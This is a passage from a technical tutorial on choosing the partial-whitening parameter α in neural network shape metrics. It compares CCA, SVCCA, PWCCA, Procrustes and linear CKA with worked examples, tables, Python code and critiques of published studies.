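This is the ridge formula applied to s² instead of s. When λ is large, the new sizes are proportional to s², so R's 10 to 1 ratio becomes 100 to 1, which is larger than the ratio under Procrustes. Setting `kernelcca=False` restores the ordinary ridge constraint. Then k in the ridge formula equals the penalty, or m times the penalty if the covariance is an average over inputs.

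Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, used a stricter procedure, nested cross-validation, to measure how much different descriptions of a movie overlap, such as the activations of an image network and embeddings of written scene descriptions. For each pair of descriptions, they split the movie into three parts and held out each part in turn. They used cross-validation within the other two parts to choose among 11 penalties. They then refitted the model with the chosen penalty and scored it on the held-out part, which had played no role in the choice. The image features and the scene descriptions overlapped strongly in *Despicable Me* and hardly at all in *Partly Cloudy*.

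Both groups held out blocks of consecutive time points, because neighbouring moments of a movie are so alike that a random split would put near-copies of the test inputs in the training set. Huang and colleagues used blocks of 12 to 16 seconds.

Their penalties are less suitable for a shape metric. They scored only the first canonical component, while a shape distance uses all of them. They also chose a new penalty for every pair and every fold, so two entries in their similarity matrix can have different amounts of whitening. This would break the triangle inequality in a distance matrix, though it does little harm when describing feature overlap.

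### Why similarity is a poor target for tuning

Choosing the α that makes the networks look most similar on held-out inputs can go wrong. In the running example, it does so even with a single α for all three pairs and no noise.

Let q be the size of a large direction divided by the size of a small one after partial whitening. It runs from 1 at α = 0 to 10 at α = 1 under every formula. The three cosines are

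R and A: q² / (q² + 2)

R and B: 2 / (q² + 2)

A and B: q / (q² + 2)

The first two cosines always add up to 1, so the mean of the three depends only on the cosine between A and B. That cosine is largest at q = √2, so maximizing the mean selects the one α at which networks A and B are equally far from R.

Minimizing the mean angle selects α = 1, where the mean is 61.5°, compared with 63.1° at α = 0, even though it sounds like the same criterion. The two criteria disagree because neither measures the quality of the alignment. Changing α changes how much weight each direction gets, so a higher similarity at one α doesn't mean that the networks match better there.

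The score used to tune α should be comparable across values of α. Classification accuracy and the correlation between predicted and actual responses in their original units both meet this requirement. Another option is to fit the alignment on training inputs, then check whether the row of the aligned Y nearest to each held-out row of X is the response to the same input. With 100 held-out inputs, chance accuracy is 1% at every α.

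### Tuning one α for the whole collection

DuPre and Poline object to tuning on more general grounds. They accept that it greatly improves the transfer of representations between networks, but argue that it "obscures the definition of similarity." One of their examples is research on how representations develop during training. Suppose a researcher compares each checkpoint of a network with its final state and retunes α each time. Under the ridge formula on normalized matrices, R and A are 59.9° apart at α = 0.01 and 32.1° apart at α = 0.1, so a change of almost 28° could come from the tuning alone. DuPre and Poline doubt that any future method will both maximize similarity and remain interpretable.

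Tuning one α on the whole collection and then fixing it partly answers this objection. The distances still form a metric, and differences between pairs come from the networks rather than from changes in α. When a user passes several data sets together to Bilenko and Gallant's package, it likewise selects one penalty for all of them.

Laboratories that each tune α on their own collections will get different values, and their distances won't be comparable. The α that predicts best also tends to fall as trials or inputs are added, even if the networks stay the same, because low-variance directions become easier to estimate. It is safer to tune α on networks and inputs that the final comparison doesn't use, publish the value, and keep it for later data.

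A tuned α also generalizes only as far as the score used to tune it. An α that works best for telling faces from houses gives weight to the directions that separate them. That weighting is useful for the task, but it isn't evidence that the other directions are unimportant.

### Choosing α with labelled networks

If we know which networks ought to be similar, we can choose the measure that best recovers this. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested seven measures on 35 image networks, all trained on the same images. They grouped the networks into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure, they calculated

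d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / √(average of the two variances)

A higher d′ means that the measure separates the families more clearly.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

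Procrustes did about two to three times as well as the two CCA variants. Linear CKA, which gives high-variance directions even more weight than Procrustes does, scored higher still. The results were similar on three other image collections. Taken at face value, these results favour a high α.

The methods compared differ in more than their weighting, though. The Procrustes score was a mean correlation between matched units on held-out images, not an angle. SVCCA drops the smallest components before comparing representations, and PWCCA reweights the canonical correlations. Wu and colleagues left both CCA variants out of their analysis of brain scans because having many voxels and few images inflated the scores. If the same inflation occurred to a lesser degree with the image networks, it would have raised all the CCA similarities and made the families harder to tell apart.

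They didn't test any α between the ends, so the best separation could lie at α = 1 or somewhere below it. The 2021 benchmark by Ding and colleagues compared CCA variants, Procrustes and CKA, but also didn't include a partly whitened metric. The GULP experiment comes closest to testing intermediate weights. In it, the penalty that best predicted disagreement between readouts was usually the one used to fit those readouts. That is a reason to use the readout's penalty instead of searching for the value that scores best on a benchmark.

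The labels also largely determine which α we select. If we label R and A as one family and B as another, the gap between the within-family and between-family cosines is largest at α = 1. If we instead group R with B, the gap for the same networks is largest at α = 0.

A good measure may not need to separate families by architecture. Networks trained on the same images might make the same information available to a linear readout but arrange it differently. CCA's low d′ would then reflect this shared information rather than a fault in the measure. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the low scores reflect shared solutions, constraints from the task, or limitations of the measures.

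They got by far the best separation, a d′ of 12.42, by fusing all seven measures into one network of similarities. Part of this gain may come from the fusion method, which sharpens clusters by strengthening links that several measures support and weakening isolated ones. Averaging the measures gave much weaker separation. They caution that the fused score can't show which property of the representations makes two networks similar, so the individual measures are still needed for that.

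Using family labels to choose α is reasonable for a practical task such as sorting new networks into known families. It is circular for testing whether the families differ, because the chosen α is already the one at which they differ most. Using separate networks to choose α and to run the test avoids this problem.

### Reading a sweep

A sweep calculates every distance at a series of α values. The sweep below applies the ridge formula to the three example networks, scaled to norm 1. The last column shows R's participation ratio after whitening.

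| α | R to A | R to B | A to B | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5° | 48.2° | 70.5° | 3.00 |
| 0.001 | 69.2° | 49.8° | 70.2° | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 59.9° | 60.1° | 69.3° | 2.66 |
| 0.1 | 32.1° | 81.2° | 75.3° | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 15.8° | 87.8° | 82.3° | 1.08 |
| 1 | 11.4° | 88.9° | 84.4° | 1.04 |

We should compare numbers within a row, not down a column, because R and A don't become more similar as α rises. Instead, the directions in which they differ stop contributing to the metric.

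The order of the pairs changes twice. At α = 0.0099, R's nearest neighbour changes from B to A. At α = 0.030, where a large direction is twice the size of a small one, B's nearest neighbour changes from R to A. A's nearest neighbour is R at every α above 0 (at α = 0, R and B are equally close to it), so only the statements about R's and B's nearest neighbours need to specify α. A grid with even steps of 0.1 would put both changes between its first two points, and the reader couldn't tell that they happen at different values of α.

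How a distance changes with α also helps show how the networks differ. As α goes from 0 to 1, the angle between R and A falls from 70.5° to 11.4°, because they share their large direction but not their small ones. The angle between R and B rises from 48.2° to 88.9°, because they share only small directions of R. Network C from the earlier section has the same three directions as R with two of the sizes swapped, and its angle from R rises from 0° to 78.1°. At α = 1 alone, B and C both look very different from R, but the sweep shows that C contains all of R's directions and B is missing the largest.

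Duong and colleagues similarly sweep their own α, which weighs mean responses against noise. They map the same toy networks at both ends of the range and in the middle, so a reader can see which networks differ only in their means and which only in their noise. Three such maps would also work for whitening, if whitening is clearly partial at the middle value. With the ridge formula, α = 0.5 would give a map almost identical to the one at α = 1.

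Checking only α = 0 and α = 1 can miss a change in which pair of networks is closer. The angle between A and B is 70.5° at α = 0 and 84.4° at α = 1, but it dips to 69.3° in between. Two networks whose directions all have equal sizes stay at the same angle at every α. If that angle were 70°, they would be closer together than A and B at both ends but further apart at some values in between.

### Checking that a conclusion holds

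A sweep can test only a specific conclusion. Whether "R is closer to A than to B" holds depends on the sign of the difference between the two distances, so we can calculate that difference at each α. The code below does this with `prepare` and `angle` from earlier.

```python
odds = np.logspace(-4, 1, 26)
for a in np.r_[0, odds / (1 + odds), 1]:
    f = lambda s: s / np.sqrt((1 - a) * s**2 + a)
    r, x, y = (prepare(M, f) for M in (R, A, B))
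    print(f"{a:.4f} {angle(r, x) - angle(r, y):6.1f}")
```

A positive difference means that B is closer to R. The difference starts at 22.3°, crosses zero near α = 0.0099 and ends at −77.5°. Successive values of α/(1 − α) in the grid differ by a constant factor because that spacing suits the ridge formula.

The grid should cover only the values of α that pass the split-half test and fall within the range for the intended readout. It doesn't matter if a conclusion fails only at values nobody has a reason to use. For the weakly penalized probe from earlier, B is closer throughout the range. A is closer at α = 0.5, but that value is outside the range, so it would be misleading to call the conclusion fragile on that basis.

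The location of the crossing is also uncertain. Repeating the sweep on random halves of the inputs shows how much the location varies, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is biased. Each repetition should use the same half at every α, because otherwise sampling noise can look like an effect of α.

A sweep also creates a multiple-testing problem. If a researcher tests ten values of α and reports the one that gives a significant result, the chance of a false positive is higher than the nominal 5%. It would be about 40% if the tests were independent, but it is lower in practice because neighbouring values of α give similar results. A permutation test can correct for this by shuffling the labels many times, recording the largest effect over the whole grid each time, and comparing the largest observed effect with those values. If the researcher instead requires the result to be significant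 at every α, no correction is necessary, since each extra value only makes the requirement harder to meet.

The average angle over a sweep depends on how the α grid is spaced. With even steps of 0.1 under the ridge formula, A is much closer to R at ten of the eleven values. The six values in the table include two at which B is clearly closer and one near-tie. A plot of the distances against α avoids this problem and takes little more space.

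### How published studies set α

Few published studies explain their value of α, and most use one end of the range.

| Study | Setting | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, brain regions and image classifiers | α = 1 | None for this value |
| Williams and colleagues, sample-size experiment | α = 0, 0.5 and 1 | To compare metrics with looser and stricter alignment |
| Lange and colleagues, layers of image classifiers | α = 0 | Ignores more transformations |
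| Bilenko and Gallant, brain scans | Penalty chosen from a grid | Best prediction of held-out responses |
| Huang and colleagues, movie features | Penalty chosen for each pair and fold | Best held-out correlation |

Ill-conditioned covariance matrices would justify α = 0.1 as well as α = 1, so they don't explain why Williams and colleagues used no whitening in both of their main analyses. Using α = 1 makes those analyses easier to interpret, because the whitening formula and the units no longer matter. But we can't tell from them whether the map of mouse brain regions would look the same, or whether early layers would still predict a classifier's accuracy, if low-variance directions had more weight.

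Lange and colleagues are the only ones in the table to give a reason for choosing a particular α in a shape metric. They say the extra invariances at α = 0 make distances easier to interpret across layers of different shapes and types. This is a fair reason, although their reduction to 100 principal components removes some of that invariance. With 1,000 images and 100 components, chance similarity would also put unrelated Gaussian responses about 74° apart at α = 0, not 90°. They checked that 1,000 images were enough by measuring how much the results varied across new sets of images, but every set of that size has the same bias. Their main conclusions don't depend on the choice of α, because they used a distance based on CKA for the main results and the shape metrics as a comparison.

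Studies that use plain Procrustes distance have also chosen α = 1, usually without mentioning α. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists orthogonal Procrustes, the angular shape metric and the partial whitening shape metric as three separate measures, though the first two correspond to the third with α = 1. A reader who searches only for "partial whitening" would therefore miss most of the studies that use α = 1.

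Software defaults probably explain some of the choices. The netrep library defaults to α = 1, while the basic class in Bilenko and Gallant's package defaults to a penalty of zero, which is unregularized CCA. Two researchers who keep the defaults can therefore end up at opposite ends of the range. In the running example, one would report that A is closer to R, and the other would report that B is closer.

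## Truncation and reweighting as alternatives

SVCCA, which truncates directions, and PWCCA, which reweights them, are variants of CCA. Like linear CKA, they also give large directions more weight than CCA does, but without an α. The table shows the similarity from each of these three methods for the example networks, along with the CCA and Procrustes cosines.

| Measure | R and A | R and B | A and B |
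|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (α = 0) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| SVCCA, 98% of variance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99.5% of variance | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| PWCCA | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.083 or 0.833 |
| Procrustes (α = 1) | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

### SVCCA and the position of the cut

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduces a fast comparison intended to ignore affine transformations. It keeps enough of each network's largest principal components to explain a set share of the variance, usually 99%, and then runs CCA on those. In terms of f, the kept directions get size 1 and the rest get size 0. The cut weakens the invariance to affine transformations, as any reduction to principal components does.

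In network R, u1 accounts for 98.04% of the variance and the two small directions account for 0.98% each. A 98% threshold therefore keeps only u1, which makes A closer to R. Raising the threshold to 99.5% keeps all three directions, which is plain CCA, and makes B closer instead.

At 99%, the cut falls between u2 and u3, which are tied. Any mixture of the two explains the same variance, so which one R keeps depends on rounding error or noise, and the same is true separately for B. If both keep u2, R and B are 60° apart, the same as R and A. If R keeps u2 and B keeps u3, they are 90° apart. Even a rotated copy of R can end up 60° from R. Ties matter less when a network keeps many directions. With 100, swapping one changes the mean correlation by at most 0.01.

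The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* gives the average canonical correlation as SVCCA's final score. When two networks keep different numbers of directions, p and p′, researchers usually take the average over the smaller number, which breaks the triangle inequality, as it does for CCA between networks of different widths. Dividing the sum of the correlations by √(pp′) before taking the arccosine gives a metric, as long as each network's cut depends on that network alone. The following function does this when its output goes into the earlier `angle` function:

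```python
def prepare_svcca(X, share=0.99):
    X = X.astype(float)
    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    U, s, _ = np.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
    total = np.cumsum(s**2) / np.sum(s**2)
    p = np.searchsorted(total, share) + 1
    return U[:, :p] / np.sqrt(p)
```

SVCCA is still in use. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it to compare attention heads, the units within a language model's layers that determine which earlier words to draw on. They recorded each head's activity on 400 reasoning questions, kept 99% of the variance because low-variance directions may reflect noise, and ran CCA on every pair of heads. They then built a graph by linking the most similar quarter of the pairs. Models whose graphs had a stronger "small-world" structure, with tight local clusters and short paths between them, did better on the reasoning questions. They preferred CCA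 to CKA because it resembles the correlations used in brain-network research, not because they considered it better in general.

They also replaced the mean correlation with a sum of Fisher-transformed correlations, atanh(ρ), which gives extra weight to correlations close to 1. As they note, the sum depends on how many directions the heads keep. With 400 questions, two unrelated heads that each keep 100 directions would score at least 47 by chance, while two heads that each keep 20 directions and correlate at 0.9 on every one would score only 29. Some links in the graph could therefore reflect how many directions a head keeps. The small-world index compares each graph with random graphs in which every head has the same number of links, which should remove part of this effect. Shuffling the questions for each pair of heads would show how much remains. The score doesn't have to be a true metric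 here, because the graph only needs a ranking of the pairs.

### PWCCA takes its weights from one network

Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced projection-weighted CCA to separate signal from noise without a hard cut. CCA finds a set of canonical variables for X, which are orthogonal patterns h₁, h₂ and so on, each a weighted sum of X's units scaled to length 1. PWCCA weights each canonical correlation by how strongly the matching pattern appears in the units:

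wᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

PWCCA = Σ wᵢρᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xⱼ is the j-th column of X. For R, the patterns can be u1, u2 and u3, with weights 10, 1 and 1. The score is 10/12 for R and A and 2/12 for R and B, the same as the cosines under the power formula at α = 0.5. (When correlations tie, the patterns aren't unique, and another choice would change these scores somewhat.)

The main problem with reweighting is that the score depends on which network supplies the weights. A and B, for example, share only u4, which has size 1 in A and size 10 in B, so the score is 1/12 with A's weights and 10/12 with B's. A partly whitened metric gives the same score in either order because it multiplies the two sizes.

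PWCCA also depends on rotation, because it sums absolute values over units. Rotating R's first two units by 45° changes R's PWCCA score with A from 0.833 to 0.854. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. That share doesn't change under rotation, but it is still asymmetric.

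Averaging the scores from both directions makes PWCCA symmetric, but it still isn't a metric, even after an arccosine. Network C has the same three directions as R, but with the sizes of the first two swapped. All the canonical correlations between R and C are 1, so the angle between them is 0° whatever the weights. But A is 33.6° from R and 62.7° from C, which violates the triangle inequality. PWCCA gives more weight to shared directions that are large in one network, but it doesn't measure how much a direction's size differs between the two networks.

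Morcos found that wide networks converge to more similar solutions than narrow ones. Chance similarity also rises with width, which inflates the scores of wide networks. Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend in trained networks using CKA. This supports the finding but doesn't settle it, because chance similarity under CKA also rises with width. A shuffled baseline at each width would help separate the two effects.

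The weights in a PWCCA implementation are also worth checking. Wu and colleagues describe them as each pattern's contribution to the original representation, but their printed formula sums the absolute values of the pattern itself. CCA scales every pattern to the same variance, so this sum depends on the shape of the pattern's distribution and not on its size in the network. Code that followed the printed formula would give nearly equal weights in most cases, so the result would be close to plain CCA. Their code may differ from the formula.

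### Linear CKA goes further than Procrustes

Linear CKA is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It weights each squared overlap by the s² of both directions, so R and A score 10,000/10,002, and R and B score 2/10,002. R's two small directions contribute 0.02% of the total, compared with 2% under Procrustes.

When every overlap is 0 or 1, as in this example, linear CKA equals the cosine that the power formula would give at α = 2, although α cannot go that high. Linear CKA is therefore a poor substitute for a low α. It also treats partial overlaps differently from Procrustes. Two one-unit networks with a correlation of 0.5 are 60° apart under Procrustes but 75.5° apart under linear CKA, which squares the correlation to 0.25.

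The score 1 − CKA isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. In the example, the distances from R to A (0.0002) and from A to B (0.9900) add up to 0.9902, which is less than the 0.9998 from R to B. Williams and colleagues point out that CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred kernel matrices, so its arccosine is a metric. The angles are 1.1° for R and A, 89.4° for A and B, and just under 90° for R and B. Computing them doesn't require a search for the best rotation, because rotating the units doesn't change a kernel matrix.

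CKA can also be combined with partial whitening. Kornblith and colleagues derived this version in 2019, using a ridge penalty on each network. Like the decoding score described earlier, it goes from CCA to linear CKA as the penalty grows. Taking the arccosine gives a metric at every fixed penalty, by the same argument as for ordinary CKA. They decided against using it for exploratory work because choosing the penalty by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and the result depends on sample size. Like DuPre and Poline, they also thought that tuning makes it less clear what similarity means. These are good objections to tuning a penalty, but weaker objections to choosing one in advance from a known readout.

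### How the substitutes perform on real networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks with the same architecture, which they trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one.

| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
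| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

SVCCA used a 99% threshold here, and the other thresholds tested didn't reveal the layer structure either. This is strong evidence against the CCA family for this kind of network, but weaker evidence about α, because the test didn't include Procrustes or any partly whitened measure.

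The ranking also changed with the architecture. In Transformers, the networks behind most language models, they compared 12 sublayers at four points in the calculation. PWCCA found the right sublayer more often than linear CKA at three of the four points. Its accuracy ranged from 87% to 96% across all four, compared with 74% to 96% for CKA. One possible reason is that these sublayers all have the same width. The layers of the image networks differ in width, so chance similarity would raise some CCA scores more than others and could produce a wrong match.

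CKA did better at only one point, where the network had just rescaled each channel separately. CCA can't detect that rescaling, but comparisons with CKA showed that it follows a consistent pattern across networks. In this case, the sizes of directions carry information that full whitening removes.

Wu and colleagues compared 35 image networks and found that the CCA variants separated model families worst. SVCCA and PWCCA agreed closely with each other and much less with the other measures. SVCCA discards small directions and PWCCA reweights correlations, so their shared CCA step probably matters more than how each treats small directions. Neither produced a stable grouping of the networks.

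Linear CKA gives extra weight to large directions, but its scores can still reflect chance similarity. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores of vision and language models against shuffled data, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, similar to the drop for Procrustes.

### When a cut is better than a smooth α

A cut makes sense when there is a known size below which directions are noise. Repeated trials can provide this. If each of n units carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value that noise alone produces over m inputs is about

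σ(√m + √n)

In the version of R with 97 noise directions, recorded over 1,600 inputs, each noise direction has size about 0.01. This corresponds to σ = 0.00025, so the floor is 0.0125. Truncating at the floor removes all the noise directions and keeps u1, u2 and u3 at full weight. The split-half angle between R and itself falls from 76.5° under CCA to 0°. The ridge formula at α = 0.09 in raw units comes fairly close. It gives the three real directions almost equal weight but leaves enough noise to produce a split-half angle of about 13°.

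Keeping a fixed percentage of variance is different from truncating at the noise floor. A 99% threshold removes the noise only if the noise accounts for less than 1% of the variance. If noise makes up half the variance and is spread over a thousand brain-scan voxels, the same threshold keeps most of the noise directions. This may be why the threshold didn't prevent the inflated scores that led Wu and colleagues to exclude SVCCA from their brain analysis.

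Truncation can also be reasonable when independent evidence indicates how many directions to keep. Kornblith and colleagues compared the pooling layer just before the output of a ten-class image network with the same layer of a retrained copy. The layer had 64 units, but they found that the two versions shared about ten dimensions. That is a clear reason to keep ten directions there, and there is no comparable reason to keep 99% of the variance.

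Partial whitening is usually a better choice than truncation when neither the noise floor nor the number of directions to keep is known. Singular values in neural data tend to decline gradually, so a cutoff will give full weight to one direction and none to another of nearly the same size. Partial whitening gives them nearly equal weight, and small errors in their estimated sizes have little effect.

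Truncation can also be combined with partial whitening, by dropping the components below the noise floor and partly whitening the rest. In the earlier `prepare` function, this means replacing the threshold in the `keep` line with the noise floor divided by the norm of the centred matrix. The distances still form a metric, even if each network has its own floor.
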